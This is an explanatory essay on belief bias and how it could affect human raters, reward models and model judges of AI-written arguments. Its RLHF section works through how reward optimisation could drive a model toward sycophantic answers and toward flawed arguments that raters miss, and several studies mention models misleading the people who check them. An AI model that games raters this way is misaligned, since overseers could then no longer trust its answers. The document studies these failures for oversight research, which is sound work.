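The sums above treat the premises and conclusion as either true or false, but most everyday beliefs are less certain. In *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning*, Evans, Thompson and Over (2015) argue that psychologists should therefore judge reasoning by probability theory and stop asking people to assume the premises are true.

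One of their examples is the argument that if the UK builds more nuclear power plants, the environment will be safer; the UK will build more; so the environment will be safer. This is modus ponens, the easiest valid form, yet many people say the conclusion doesn't follow. By the traditional standard, they have made a simple mistake.

The uncertainty of a statement is one minus its probability. An argument is probabilistically valid if, for anyone whose probabilities are consistent with one another, the uncertainty of the conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. If a person gives the two premises of a modus ponens argument probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the uncertainties are 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.3, so the person must give the conclusion a probability of at least 0.7. If they give the premises probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 instead, the uncertainties add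 up to 1.7, and the rule allows any probability for the conclusion. Someone who strongly doubts the premises can therefore reject the conclusion without breaking the rule.

A stricter standard is coherence, which requires all of a person's probabilities to obey the laws of probability. Evans, Thompson and Over treat the probability of "if P then Q" as the probability of Q supposing that P is true. Call this x, and call the probability of P itself y. The probability of Q must then lie between two limits:

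lowest: xy

highest: xy + (1 − y)

The lower limit assumes that Q never happens without P, and the upper limit assumes that Q always happens when P does not. Suppose a person is 90 per cent sure that the UK will build the plants but gives only a 30 per cent chance that the environment will be safer if it does. That person must give the conclusion a probability between 0.27 and 0.37, so although the argument is valid, it would be incoherent for them to believe its conclusion.

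There is nothing wrong with this kind of resistance, so researchers need to distinguish it from real error. Evans, Thompson and Over asked people for the probabilities of premises and conclusions, and found that the answers met both standards more often than chance. People did much better when they saw the statements together as an argument than when they judged them in separate tasks.

Cruz, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, applied the coherence standard to belief bias. They varied how believable the premises of conditional arguments were and checked whether people's inferences were coherent. For most of the arguments, people were coherent more often than chance, whether or not the premises were believable. Their most common error was having too little confidence in arguments with unbelievable premises. In the nuclear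 example, that would mean giving the conclusion a probability of, say, 0.15, which is lower than the person's own doubts justify.

Much apparent belief bias may therefore be coherent doubt about premises, plus some excess scepticism. Cruz and colleagues conclude that psychologists don't need two reasoning processes to explain belief bias. Their result shows that one process could be enough for these judgments, but not that there is only one. The result also concerns doubts about premises, whereas in many of the syllogism experiments, including Keller and colleagues' studies, the premises contained nonsense words, so people had no beliefs about them. Belief in the conclusion still changed what people accepted in those experiments.

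### Prior belief and the quality of a study

A similar defence applies to the death penalty experiment. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, points out that not every bias in how people read research is a mistake by normative standards. If someone has good grounds for thinking that the death penalty deters murder, a study that finds the opposite is more likely than usual to be flawed.

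Suppose that half of all studies are careful and reach the right result 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are careless and no better than a coin toss. A reader is 80 per cent sure that the death penalty deters. If a study finds deterrence, this reader should think there is a 60 per cent chance that it was careful. If it finds no deterrence, the chance falls to 34 per cent. For an opponent who is only 20 per cent sure, the chance should be 34 per cent if the study finds deterrence and 60 per cent if it doesn't. Two unbiased readers would therefore disagree about which study was better, much as the Stanford students did.

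The supporter should still learn from the unwelcome study. By Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence, confidence in deterrence should fall from 80 to 63 per cent. In *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, Gerber and Green (1999) built a formal model of both this kind of learning and biased learning to work out which findings count as evidence of bias. We can't count a low rating for an unwelcome study as evidence of bias without knowing how strong the reader's earlier evidence was.

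In this example, the two results cancel out, so reading both studies should bring the supporter back to exactly 80 per cent. Polarisation would then be a sign of bias, but that conclusion depends on the assumptions. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that groups can move apart after seeing the same mixed evidence even if everyone evaluates it without bias.

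### When belief still misleads

None of this helps a person whose task is to check the reasoning. A teacher marking a proof already knows the theorem is true, so its truth can't show whether the student proved it. The teacher has to check whether each step follows, and any credit for the correct last line makes the mark less informative about the student's reasoning. Similarly, people who want an independent check on a belief don't get one if they accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion.

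Belief also misleads when it is wrong. The calculation with 60 sound arguments in every 100 applies to someone who knows for certain whether the conclusion is true. If their opinion about conclusions is right only 80 per cent of the time, whatever the argument, then an argument whose conclusion they think is false still has a 37.5 per cent chance of being sound, rather than zero. Someone who rejects all such arguments will reject a fifth of the sound ones, and those could have corrected their mistakes. In politics the two sides often hold opposite beliefs about the same factual question, so at least one side's beliefs are a bad guide.

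A subtler error is to count the same belief twice. Take the supporter who is 80 per cent sure of deterrence and therefore thinks that the unwelcome study has only a 34 per cent chance of being careful. That low figure already includes the 80 per cent. If the reader now treats 34 per cent as a neutral fact about the study, and uses it to decide how far the study should move them from 80 per cent, the prior belief has done its work two times over. Here is the supporter's confidence in deterrence, in per cent, if they make this mistake and if they don't:

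| | Before reading | After the unwelcome study only | After both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior belief counted once | 80 | 63 | 80 |
| Prior belief counted twice | 80 | 70 | 87 |

An opponent who makes the same mistake goes from 20 per cent to 13. The two sides have read the same balanced evidence and moved further apart, as Lord and colleagues said their students did. A reader who counts a belief twice still moves towards each study, but too little when the study is unwelcome and slightly too much when it is welcome. Guess and Coppock's finding that people move towards the evidence therefore doesn't rule out this mistake. To detect it, researchers would have to know how far each person should have moved.

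## What belief bias predicts for raters of AI-written arguments

Like the teacher marking a proof, a rater who scores an AI model's reasoning often has an opinion about the conclusion before reading the argument for it. The syllogism experiments suggest which mistakes such a rater will make, but this inference from one task to another needs testing on actual raters.

Below, a conclusion is "expected" if the rater already thinks it is true and "unexpected" if the rater thinks it is false. The rater's task is to approve valid arguments and reject invalid ones.

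### If raters approved arguments as students did

Suppose that raters approve arguments at the rates Evans and colleagues found in their second experiment, and that they see 100 arguments of each of the four kinds:

| | Expected conclusion | Unexpected conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments approved, out of 100 | 86 | 62 |
| Invalid arguments approved, out of 100 | 66 | 13 |
| Approved arguments that are valid | 57% | 83% |
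| Rejected arguments that are invalid | 71% | 70% |

Raters approve an invalid argument for an expected conclusion slightly more often than a valid argument for an unexpected one. Of the 152 approvals of arguments for expected conclusions, 86 (57 per cent) were of valid arguments. Half of all the arguments were valid, so learning that a rater approved an argument raises the chance that it is valid by only 7 percentage points when the conclusion is expected, compared with 33 points when it is unexpected. Rejections are about equally informative in both cases.

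Approvals can be less reliable for expected conclusions than for unexpected ones even if raters reason equally well about both kinds. In the earlier example, where the person's d' is always 1 and only the criterion shifts, 57 per cent of approvals would be right for expected conclusions and 74 per cent for unexpected ones.

A better AI model would produce more valid arguments, which would make all approvals more reliable. But if 80 per cent of arguments were valid, 16 per cent of approved arguments for expected conclusions would still be invalid, about three times the 5 per cent for unexpected ones.

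### What a reward model would learn

Developers often ask raters which of two answers is better, instead of asking them to approve or reject each one. To see how belief bias would affect a reward model trained on such choices, suppose that a rater gives each argument a score:

score = a × validity + b × believability

Validity is 1 for a valid argument and 0 for an invalid one, and believability is 1 for an expected conclusion and 0 for an unexpected one. The weights a and b are how much each of them matters to the rater. Under the logistic rule, also called the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that the rater prefers the first argument depends only on the difference between the scores:

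P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(score 1 − score 2)</sup>)

The 1983 acceptance rates give a rough idea of the weights. Converting them with signal detection theory, and allowing for the fact that a rater comparing two arguments has two uncertain impressions instead of one, gives an a of about 1.2 and a b of about 1.3. (These are averages, so they leave out the belief-by-logic interaction.) The rule then predicts these choices:

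| First argument | Second argument | Chance that the rater prefers the first |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Invalid, same conclusion | 77% |
| Valid, expected | Valid, unexpected | 79% |
| Valid, expected | Invalid, unexpected | 92% |
| Valid, unexpected | Invalid, expected | 48% |

A reward model that uses the same rule and is trained on enough comparisons will recover both weights. It will reward valid reasoning, as the developer wanted, but it will also add 1.3 to the reward of any answer that reaches the conclusion raters expect. The comparisons contain no information that identifies this bonus as a mistake.

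The reward model learns from many raters, so beliefs on which they are evenly split will mostly cancel out, but beliefs that nearly all of them share won't. The bias should therefore favour conventional wisdom over any individual rater's opinions.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) examine a closely related problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward model built from human judgments. Sycophancy here means that a model endorses a false belief the user has expressed. The rater may or may not share that belief. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs, and conjecture that the resulting bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers.

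Much of their mathematics also applies here. Comparisons between answers to a question determine only the differences between their rewards, since adding 5 to every reward would change no comparison. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the belief and the other corrects it, can create a difference in reward between the two groups of answers. Similarly, raters can teach a reward model to prefer expected conclusions only through pairs with different conclusions.

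Training can then turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in how often a model gives each answer. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e<sup>β × (difference in reward)</sup>, where β is how strongly the developer optimises for reward. Suppose that the correct answer to a question is surprising, and that before training a model gives a valid argument for it half of the time and an invalid argument for the expected answer the other half. The invalid argument's reward is only 0.1 higher (1.3 minus 1.2). With β at 1, the trained model would give the invalid argument 52 per cent of the time, but with β at 10 it would do so 73 per cent of the time, and with β at 20, 88 per cent.

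Developers can also have the model write several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. The size of the gap then makes no difference. With four answers, the model will give the invalid argument 94 per cent of the time, because only one of the four has to be invalid.

If the weights were reversed, the same pressure would favour the valid argument just as strongly. The 1983 rates of 66 and 62 per cent are much too close to show which weight is larger for students, let alone for raters.

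There is some evidence that what reward models favour affects which answers a system gives. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

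Average rewards can be misleading, however, because some invalid arguments are easier to spot than others. Suppose that nine out of ten invalid arguments for an expected conclusion contain a subtle flaw, and that raters prefer each of these to a valid argument for an unexpected conclusion 60 per cent of the time. The tenth contains a glaring mistake and loses 99 per cent of its comparisons. The average reward of the ten is slightly below that of the valid argument, so very gentle training would move the model towards valid reasoning. Stronger training would move it away, because it would remove the argument with the glaring mistake and favour the other nine. With β at 10, the model would give an invalid argument 98 per cent of the time, up from half. Training of this kind selects for flaws that raters miss, and if belief bias carries over, those will often be in arguments for conclusions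 that raters expect.

### When both arguments have the same conclusion

Psychologists disagree about whether belief lowers the bar for accepting an argument or makes reasoning worse, and the difference matters when a rater compares two arguments for the same conclusion. If the rater only sets a lower bar for conclusions they expect, that bar applies to both arguments and can't affect which one they prefer. The same is true if a believable conclusion makes both arguments seem stronger by the same amount, because the increase cancels out when their scores are compared.

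If raters scrutinise arguments for expected conclusions less, the bias doesn't cancel. The weight on validity, a, is then smaller for those conclusions, and they will more often choose the wrong argument. For someone comparing a valid argument with an invalid one, signal detection theory gives

proportion correct = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ reverses the function z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The pooled d' values from the second 1983 experiment were 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones. If those values reflect a real difference in reasoning, raters should choose correctly 68 per cent of the time when the shared conclusion is expected and 84 per cent when it is unexpected. If only the criterion shifts, the two percentages should be equal.

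The accounts also differ in what they predict for the reward model. If only the criterion shifts, the reward model gives higher scores to arguments for expected conclusions but rewards valid reasoning equally whatever the conclusion. If raters scrutinise arguments for unexpected conclusions more closely, the weight on validity is about 0.8 for expected conclusions and 1.7 for unexpected ones. An AI model trained on these unequal weights would gain the least from reasoning well when it argued for something raters already believed.

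The closest laboratory test is in Trippas's thesis, where students had to pick the valid one of two syllogisms with identical conclusions. With both syllogisms in view, 20 students were right 69 per cent of the time for believable conclusions and 71 per cent for unbelievable ones. Another 30 students scored 67 and 69 per cent. In a later experiment, 52 students who could see only one set of premises at a time scored 72 and 77 per cent (p = .048). That gap is less than a third of the 16 points that the 1983 figures imply. But *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* reports further experiments that replicated the effect, so the bias probably doesn't cancel completely.

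Trippas's explanation was that seeing two syllogisms side by side draws attention to the premises. The two often differed only in the order of their terms, so students could see the difference in structure. Two AI-written answers of several hundred words are rarely so easy to compare. Raters will usually have to read one and then the other, which is more like the version with hidden premises.

Trippas also included pairs with different conclusions, and the results don't fit the reward-model calculation well. In some pairs the valid argument had the believable conclusion, and in others the unbelievable one. With weights of 1.2 and 1.3, the calculation predicts 92 per cent correct on the first kind of pair and 48 per cent on the second. Students scored 67 per cent on both kinds in one experiment, and 71 and 68 per cent in the next. Even when they could see only one set of premises at a time,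 they scored 77 and 73 per cent, and the difference was not significant.

If raters behave like these students, b may be close to zero in comparisons, and belief bias would matter mainly when raters approve or score answers one at a time. But the students knew that exactly one argument in each pair was valid, so they had a reason to keep looking for the flaw. Raters usually don't have that assurance. Both arguments may be valid, or both invalid, and a rater can choose the one with the more believable conclusion without feeling that they have missed a flaw.

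### Five predictions

Researchers can test these predictions with arguments whose validity is known. As in the 1983 study, a separate group should rate how believable the conclusions are before the raters see any of the arguments.

1. False approvals should cluster on expected conclusions. With equal numbers of the four kinds of argument, the 1983 rates put 66 out of every 79 false approvals there. Both a lower criterion and reduced scrutiny predict this, so an even spread would be evidence that belief bias doesn't carry over to raters at all.

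2. Raters should reject correct but surprising answers more often than equally well-argued unsurprising ones. The 1983 rates are 38 and 14 per cent. The arguments need to have the same form, because surprising answers may otherwise just be harder to follow.

3. Time pressure should do most of its damage where logic and belief conflict, instead of just making raters guess more. If the parallel-processing model that Trippas and colleagues defend is right, it should largely spare very simple arguments. Tiredness might have similar effects to a deadline. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit training data for this broader kind of problem, in which labels shift with the state of the rater.

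4. More able raters should make fewer mistakes, but their advantage should be largest on unexpected conclusions. The d' values that Trippas and colleagues report for more and less reflective students can be converted into accuracy on pairs with the same conclusion. The more reflective students would choose correctly 84 per cent of the time for unexpected conclusions and 74 per cent for expected ones. The others would score 64 and 65 per cent. Hiring better reasoners would therefore improve the ratings overall while introducing a gap that the weaker reasoners don't have.

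5. Belief should matter less when raters compare two arguments for the same conclusion than when they approve arguments one at a time. If raters are equally accurate for expected and unexpected conclusions, a shift in the criterion is enough to explain their bias. If they are less accurate for expected ones, they are probably giving those arguments less scrutiny.

### Where the inference could fail

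Unlike a syllogism, an AI-written argument may have dozens of steps, and its flaw is often a false claim rather than an invalid inference. Length could strengthen the bias, because people who lose track of an argument may judge it by whether they believe its conclusion. It could also weaken the bias, because a longer argument gives raters more chances to notice an error.

Many raters are also better equipped than undergraduates. An expert may recognise a standard mistake on sight, and a rater who can run the code or look up the source needn't rely on an impression of the argument's strength. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) examines whether confirmation bias persists in model judges that can gather their own evidence, and its title suggests that it does. According to the paper, earlier studies of bias in model judges covered only those that read a transcript and could not use tools. For human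 raters, tools might even widen the gap between how they treat expected and unexpected conclusions, because people who scrutinise only what they disbelieve will run the check mainly when the answer surprises them.

In the worked example, expected and unexpected conclusions are also equally likely to have a valid argument behind them. In practice, expected conclusions are often true, and a competent model may usually argue well for them. Suppose that 90 per cent of its arguments for expected conclusions are valid, but only 50 per cent of those for unexpected ones. Approved arguments would then be valid 92 per cent of the time when the conclusion was expected and 83 per cent when it was not, which reverses the order in the first table. A developer could reasonably trust approvals of expected conclusions more, but the rater would have added very little to that trust, since approval raises the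 chance that an argument is valid only from 90 to 92 per cent.

When raters are asked only whether an answer is correct, their knowledge of the subject is evidence, and using it is no more a bias than in the everyday cases where prior belief helps people judge an argument. Whether such ratings also produce good reasoning depends on how often bad reasoning leads to correct answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models very rarely reached the right answer to a mathematics problem through invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible wrong answers. When models had to say which of two responses was better, a task where guessing would be right half the time, the three models with reported figures chose correctly but gave a flawed critique between 26 and 44 per cent of the time. Belief bias should therefore do more harm on questions with only a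 few possible answers, such as whether a policy works or which of two explanations is right.

Rare cases can still matter if training rewards them. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) compared the rewards that automatic methods gave to different kinds of solution, and found that lucky guesses earned about as much as sound solutions. Solutions with good reasoning and a wrong answer earned about as little as those with bad reasoning and a wrong answer. Two of the methods were reward models meant to judge the reasoning. So a reward can depend mostly on the answer even when nobody intends it to and no human belief is involved.

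Finally, a persuasive argument can change how believable its conclusion seems, but the predictions treat believability as fixed before the rater reads the argument. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible the answers to common-sense questions were. Model-written arguments for an answer raised its average rating, and arguments against it lowered it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, also found that plausible explanations lowered the average criterion for acceptance across 14 model judges, with no clear change in discriminability. A rater may therefore find a conclusion believable after reading the argument even if they would have called it unexpected beforehand, and believability ratings collected in advance would miss that change.

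## Tests with human raters and model judges

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of these predictions, which would give raters AI-written arguments, half of them invalid, for conclusions the raters already believed or disbelieved. The closest experiments with people vary what participants expect of the AI or which side of a question it argues. Most experiments that vary validity and believability independently in an AI setting have used language models as the participants.

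### Checking a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies of people who had to check a model's answers to questions they couldn't easily answer themselves. The work is part of research on scalable oversight, or how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Participants in both studies knew that the model was usually but not always right.

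In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse if they went beyond a single exchange with the model. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest, which takes no skill at judging arguments.

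The first new study therefore used questions that few participants would know the answers to. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a probability for each answer, asked an early chatbot (GPT-3.5) about the question, and then gave new probabilities. Half of them also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. The researchers had tested the model on every question in advance and chose each person's four so that the model's answer was right on exactly three.

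Participants were right 55 per cent of the time on their own, slightly better than guessing, and 71 per cent of the time after the conversation. That is a large improvement, but they would have scored 75 per cent by copying the model's advance answer every time.

Participants moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues measured this in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an answer is right to the probability that it is wrong. The average move was 1.51 when the model was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Moves of that size would take someone from 50 per cent confidence in the model's answer to about 82 and 69 per cent, respectively.

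People gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's advance answer was wrong. Given their overall accuracy, they must have been right in about 82 per cent of the cases where the model was right. So they could spot some of its mistakes, but they also rejected roughly 100 of its correct answers, and they would have been more accurate overall if they had always accepted its answer.

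Some of those catches took little skill, because in 20 of the 72 conversations GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer after all and the participant only had to agree. In 40 others, the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work on a model that was consistently wrong or good at deception.

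Participants also took several reasoning tests. Accuracy on the main task correlated only weakly with syllogism scores (r = .15), which accounted for about 2 per cent of the differences in accuracy between people. The correlation with numeracy was slightly stronger (r = .25), and the correlation with a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test was not significant. Each person answered only four questions, so the accuracy measure is noisy and the true correlations may be higher.

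### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues gave people much better conditions in their second study. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom worked through 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question they gave a probability, read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, and gave a second probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online before giving a third. GPT-4's answers were right 75 per cent of the time. Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

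The lists of questions didn't help. Participants were right 73 per cent of the time with them and 74 per cent without. The lists may not have been very good, since experts thought only about 40 per cent of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

Online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a second wave, in which the researchers offered participants $15 for every correct answer. As in the first study, people moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones.

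Some of this trust is reasonable. Someone who knows no Lojban and hears that the model is right three times out of four should give its answer a 75 per cent chance, even when it is wrong. But research should then lower their confidence in the wrong answers. If they weigh evidence correctly, each finding changes their log-odds according to how much more likely that finding is if the answer is right than if it is wrong. Averaged over the wrong answers, those changes must be negative, or zero if the research is uninformative.

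Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, whether or not the claim was relevant to the answer. One question depended on which of two Lojban words means "cry". Both translations began with the same words for "at the funeral", so a person who looked those words up would confirm part of GPT-4's reasoning without learning which translation was correct.

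Another explanation is that people trusted the model's answer too little when they first read it, and their trust rose to the right level as they did their research. The main experiment can't rule this out, because everyone saw the answer before starting their research.

A comparison group of ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73 per cent, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 for people who saw GPT-4's answer without the list. Two of the ten scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two scored only 50 and 58 per cent. Seeing the answer first may have pulled everyone towards the model's own 75 per cent, including people who would have done better without it, but this is a guess because the group had only ten people.

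Both studies concern automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, which is related to belief bias but distinct from it. Belief bias starts from an opinion about the conclusion, and most of these participants had no firm opinion about Lojban or the rules of evidence. The two biases can lead to the same mistake, because raters who trust a model come to expect its answer once they have read it. But trust in a model should raise approval of all its answers, whereas belief bias should raise approval only of answers that agree with what raters already think.

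### Opinions about AI as a writer

People can also expect too little of an AI. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked 129 students at a Chinese university to rate the logical argumentation of two texts from 1 to 5. Both texts discussed why Chinese children lack critical thinking skills, one written by Baidu's chatbot Wenxin Yiyan and the other by a student. The researchers didn't reveal which was which, but about nine in ten students guessed correctly.

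Eighty undergraduates heard a 30-minute lecture on logical argumentation before rating the texts. They gave the AI-written text an average of 3.46 and the human-written text 3.78. The other 49 students, who were on master's courses and heard no lecture, gave 3.56 and 4.20. Only the ratings of the human-written text differed reliably between the groups.

Cun and colleagues describe the human-written text as lively but opinionated and weak in its reasoning. They think the lecture made students more critical of that text. This is plausible, but the groups also differed in level of study, so the lecture may not be the cause. The AI-written text was well organised but cited research that doesn't exist. Students who preferred it mistook the invented studies for real evidence.

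In a follow-up survey of 233 students, opinions about AI's logical ability predicted which text they rated higher (p = .001). Cun and colleagues conclude that people's preconceptions about AI influence their ratings, but students who rated the AI-written text lower had a better average opinion of AI's logic (3.76) than those who rated it higher (3.46). The labels may be reversed, but as printed these averages don't support the conclusion. Neither part of the study measured what students already believed about children and critical thinking, so the study can't show whether they had a belief bias.

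Presentation can also affect judgments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that changing how one side of an AI debate presented its case shifted the verdicts of 369 participants towards that side by 8.6 percentage points.

### Separating belief from argument quality

*For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* reports an experiment that separated prior belief from argument quality in everyday arguments, such as those on social media. Psychologists first measured people's belief in eight claims, then had them judge good and bad arguments. Belief affected the ratings more than argument quality did. FORRT's entry in an online atlas of replications, *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, lists one successful replication.

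Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023), in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, also examined whether belief changes how well people tell good arguments from bad ones. In a signal detection analysis, people did this better when they believed more strongly, whereas in the 1983 figures they did it better when they disbelieved the conclusion. The 2023 finding is not secure, since another analysis of the same data gave a different result, possibly because the two methods make different assumptions about how belief and ratings are related.

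None of that work tested people rating AI-written arguments. The closest study that did, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), varied people's prior beliefs and the side a model argued for, but not the quality of the argument.

The study's 507 participants judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. They chose between a true and a false claim, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In each condition, about half started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed is more likely to accept a false claim about US policy on them in the 1970s.

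In one condition, a single copy of the model argued for one of the two claims and participants could question it. Accuracy went from 51 to 49 per cent, so the model misled about as many people as it corrected. In another condition, participants read a debate between two copies of the model, and accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent (p = .028). People who were less confident beforehand gained about 4 points more from debates than the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

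These results show that people sometimes give up a false belief after reading AI-written arguments. They don't show whether the belief made people overlook flaws in the arguments, because Carro and colleagues didn't plant any flaws. The two sides also may not have argued equally well. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a model judge rated arguments as clearer and better supported when they went against the prior beliefs of the models that wrote them. An experiment on belief bias would need to check the quality of each side's arguments separately.

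### Language models on syllogisms

Belief bias is easier to test in model judges, because researchers can give a model the same four kinds of problem that Evans and colleagues gave to students. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues did this with people and models in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). The models, which included GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, are now several generations old. A content effect is any influence of a problem's subject matter on judgments of its logic, and belief bias is one example.

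People and models were all more accurate when logic and belief agreed. Both tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. In people, GPT-3.5 and two versions of PaLM 2, validity had a significantly larger effect on judgments when the conclusion was unbelievable. This belief-by-logic interaction was not significant in a smaller PaLM 2 or an older model, Chinchilla. Models also tended to make mistakes on the same problems as people.

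Lampinen and colleagues offered two explanations. Models may copy human mistakes from their training text. Or, because most of that text describes familiar and believable situations, they may learn that a believable statement is usually the right one to predict. If the second explanation is correct, models pick up the bias for much the same reason that prior belief helps people in everyday life.

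More recent models show a smaller bias, especially when they reason in writing before they answer. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten fairly small open models on syllogisms that covered all 64 types. Converted from accuracy into acceptance rates, the percentages for two models from the Qwen family are:

| Model and method | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
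|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | 100 | 61 | 33 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning | 99 | 93 | 13 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | 97 | 61 | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B, written reasoning | 95 | 93 | 1 | 0 |

When Qwen2.5 answered immediately, it accepted believable conclusions 35 percentage points more often than unbelievable ones, close to the 38.5-point gap in the second 1983 experiment. Written reasoning reduced Qwen2.5's gap to 10 points and Qwen3's from 21 points to about 1.

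Neither model showed the belief-by-logic interaction found in people. When Qwen3 answered immediately, it accepted valid arguments 88 points more often than invalid ones if the conclusion was believable, but only 58 points more often if it was unbelievable. The corresponding d' values are about 3.3 and 2.2, but they are imprecise because the model made so few mistakes on some kinds of problem. Its typical error was to reject a valid argument for a false conclusion, whereas the students in 1983 were more likely to accept an invalid argument for a true one.

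Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. They averaged these lists for the arguments a model labeled valid, then subtracted the average for those it labeled invalid. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that runs from "invalid" to "valid". They found a second direction, from "false" to "true", by having the model judge the conclusions on their own.

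The directions for validity and truth had an average cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For comparison, the similarity between validity and harmlessness was slightly below zero. Adding the "true" direction to a model's internal state could change its answer from "invalid" to "valid", and models in which the two directions were more alike tended to have larger content effects. These results are fairly strong evidence that the models partly confuse truth with validity. They also resemble the scoring rule used for the reward model, in which believability adds a fixed amount to an argument's score.

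Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*. Accuracy was 10.8 points higher on average when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The difference was under 2 points for the best models and 47 points for the worst.

The larger figures may have little to do with belief. Half of the 160 syllogisms used nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues grouped the nonsense conclusions with the unbelievable ones. As a result, 64 of the 82 problems on which logic and belief supposedly agreed were invalid, while 58 of the 78 on which they supposedly conflicted were valid. A model that called every argument invalid would appear to have a 52-point belief bias. The results for the best models are more informative, because a model that gets nearly everything right can't have much bias of any kind.

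A 2026 task in SemEval, a series of competitions for language-processing systems, measures how content effects vary across languages. *DERELAB* (2026) reports that models have trouble changing a conclusion they have already reached when new information conflicts with it, with significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Extended reasoning reduced this bias in a Qwen3 model.

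### Model judges with an assigned belief

Carro and colleagues also repeated their experiment with model judges. They gave each judge a correct or a false general belief by writing it into the judge's instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Assigned belief | Before a debate | After a debate | Before a single adviser | After a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
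| Correct | 91 | 93 | 92 | 75 |
| False | 13 | 8 | 11 | 21 |

The single adviser argued for the right answer half the time, and its arguments brought the two groups of judges closer together. Debates moved them slightly further apart, although both groups read the same arguments for both sides. The students in the 1979 death penalty experiment also reported moving further apart after reading mixed evidence.

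Debates affected other models differently. Among judges with a false belief, accuracy rose from 4 to 20 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 17 to 6 per cent for GPT-5.2.

An assigned belief may not work like a real one, because a model told to believe something may stick to it just to follow instructions, however strong it finds the opposing arguments. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so the results provide little evidence about how a model with a sincere false belief would respond.

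### Judges that read an explanation

Cai and colleagues reversed the usual belief-bias design by keeping the answer the same and changing the argument for it. Their judges were 14 models that can process both images and text. Each judge received an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

The main set contained 180 proposed answers, 96 of them wrong, to questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. Judges saw each answer with no explanation and with several kinds of explanation by GPT-5.4 mini. One kind was a plain justification, another was the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had produced along with the answer, and the rest used one of 41 persuasion techniques. The average percentages that judges accepted were:

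| | No explanation | Plain justification | Reasoning | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 77 | 87 | 88 | 87 |
| Wrong answers | 58 | 70 | 71 | 70 |

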